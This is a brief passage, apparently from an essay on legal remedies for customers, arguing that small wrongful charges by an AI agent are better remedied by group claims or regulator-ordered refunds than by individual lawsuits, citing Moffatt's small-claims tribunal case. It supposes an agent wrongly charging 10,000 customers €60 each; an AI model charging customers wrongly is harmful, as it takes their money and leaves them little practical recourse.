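Customers do best because they have usually dealt with a firm that owes them a duty and has something to lose. Yet many financial errors are too small to be worth a lawsuit. If an agent wrongly charges 10,000 customers €60 each, the firm gains €600,000, but hardly any of them will hire a lawyer to get their money back. Moffatt's claim was practical because the tribunal handled small disputes cheaply. For losses like these, a group claim or a regulator's order to refund everyone helps customers more than a clear right to sue.
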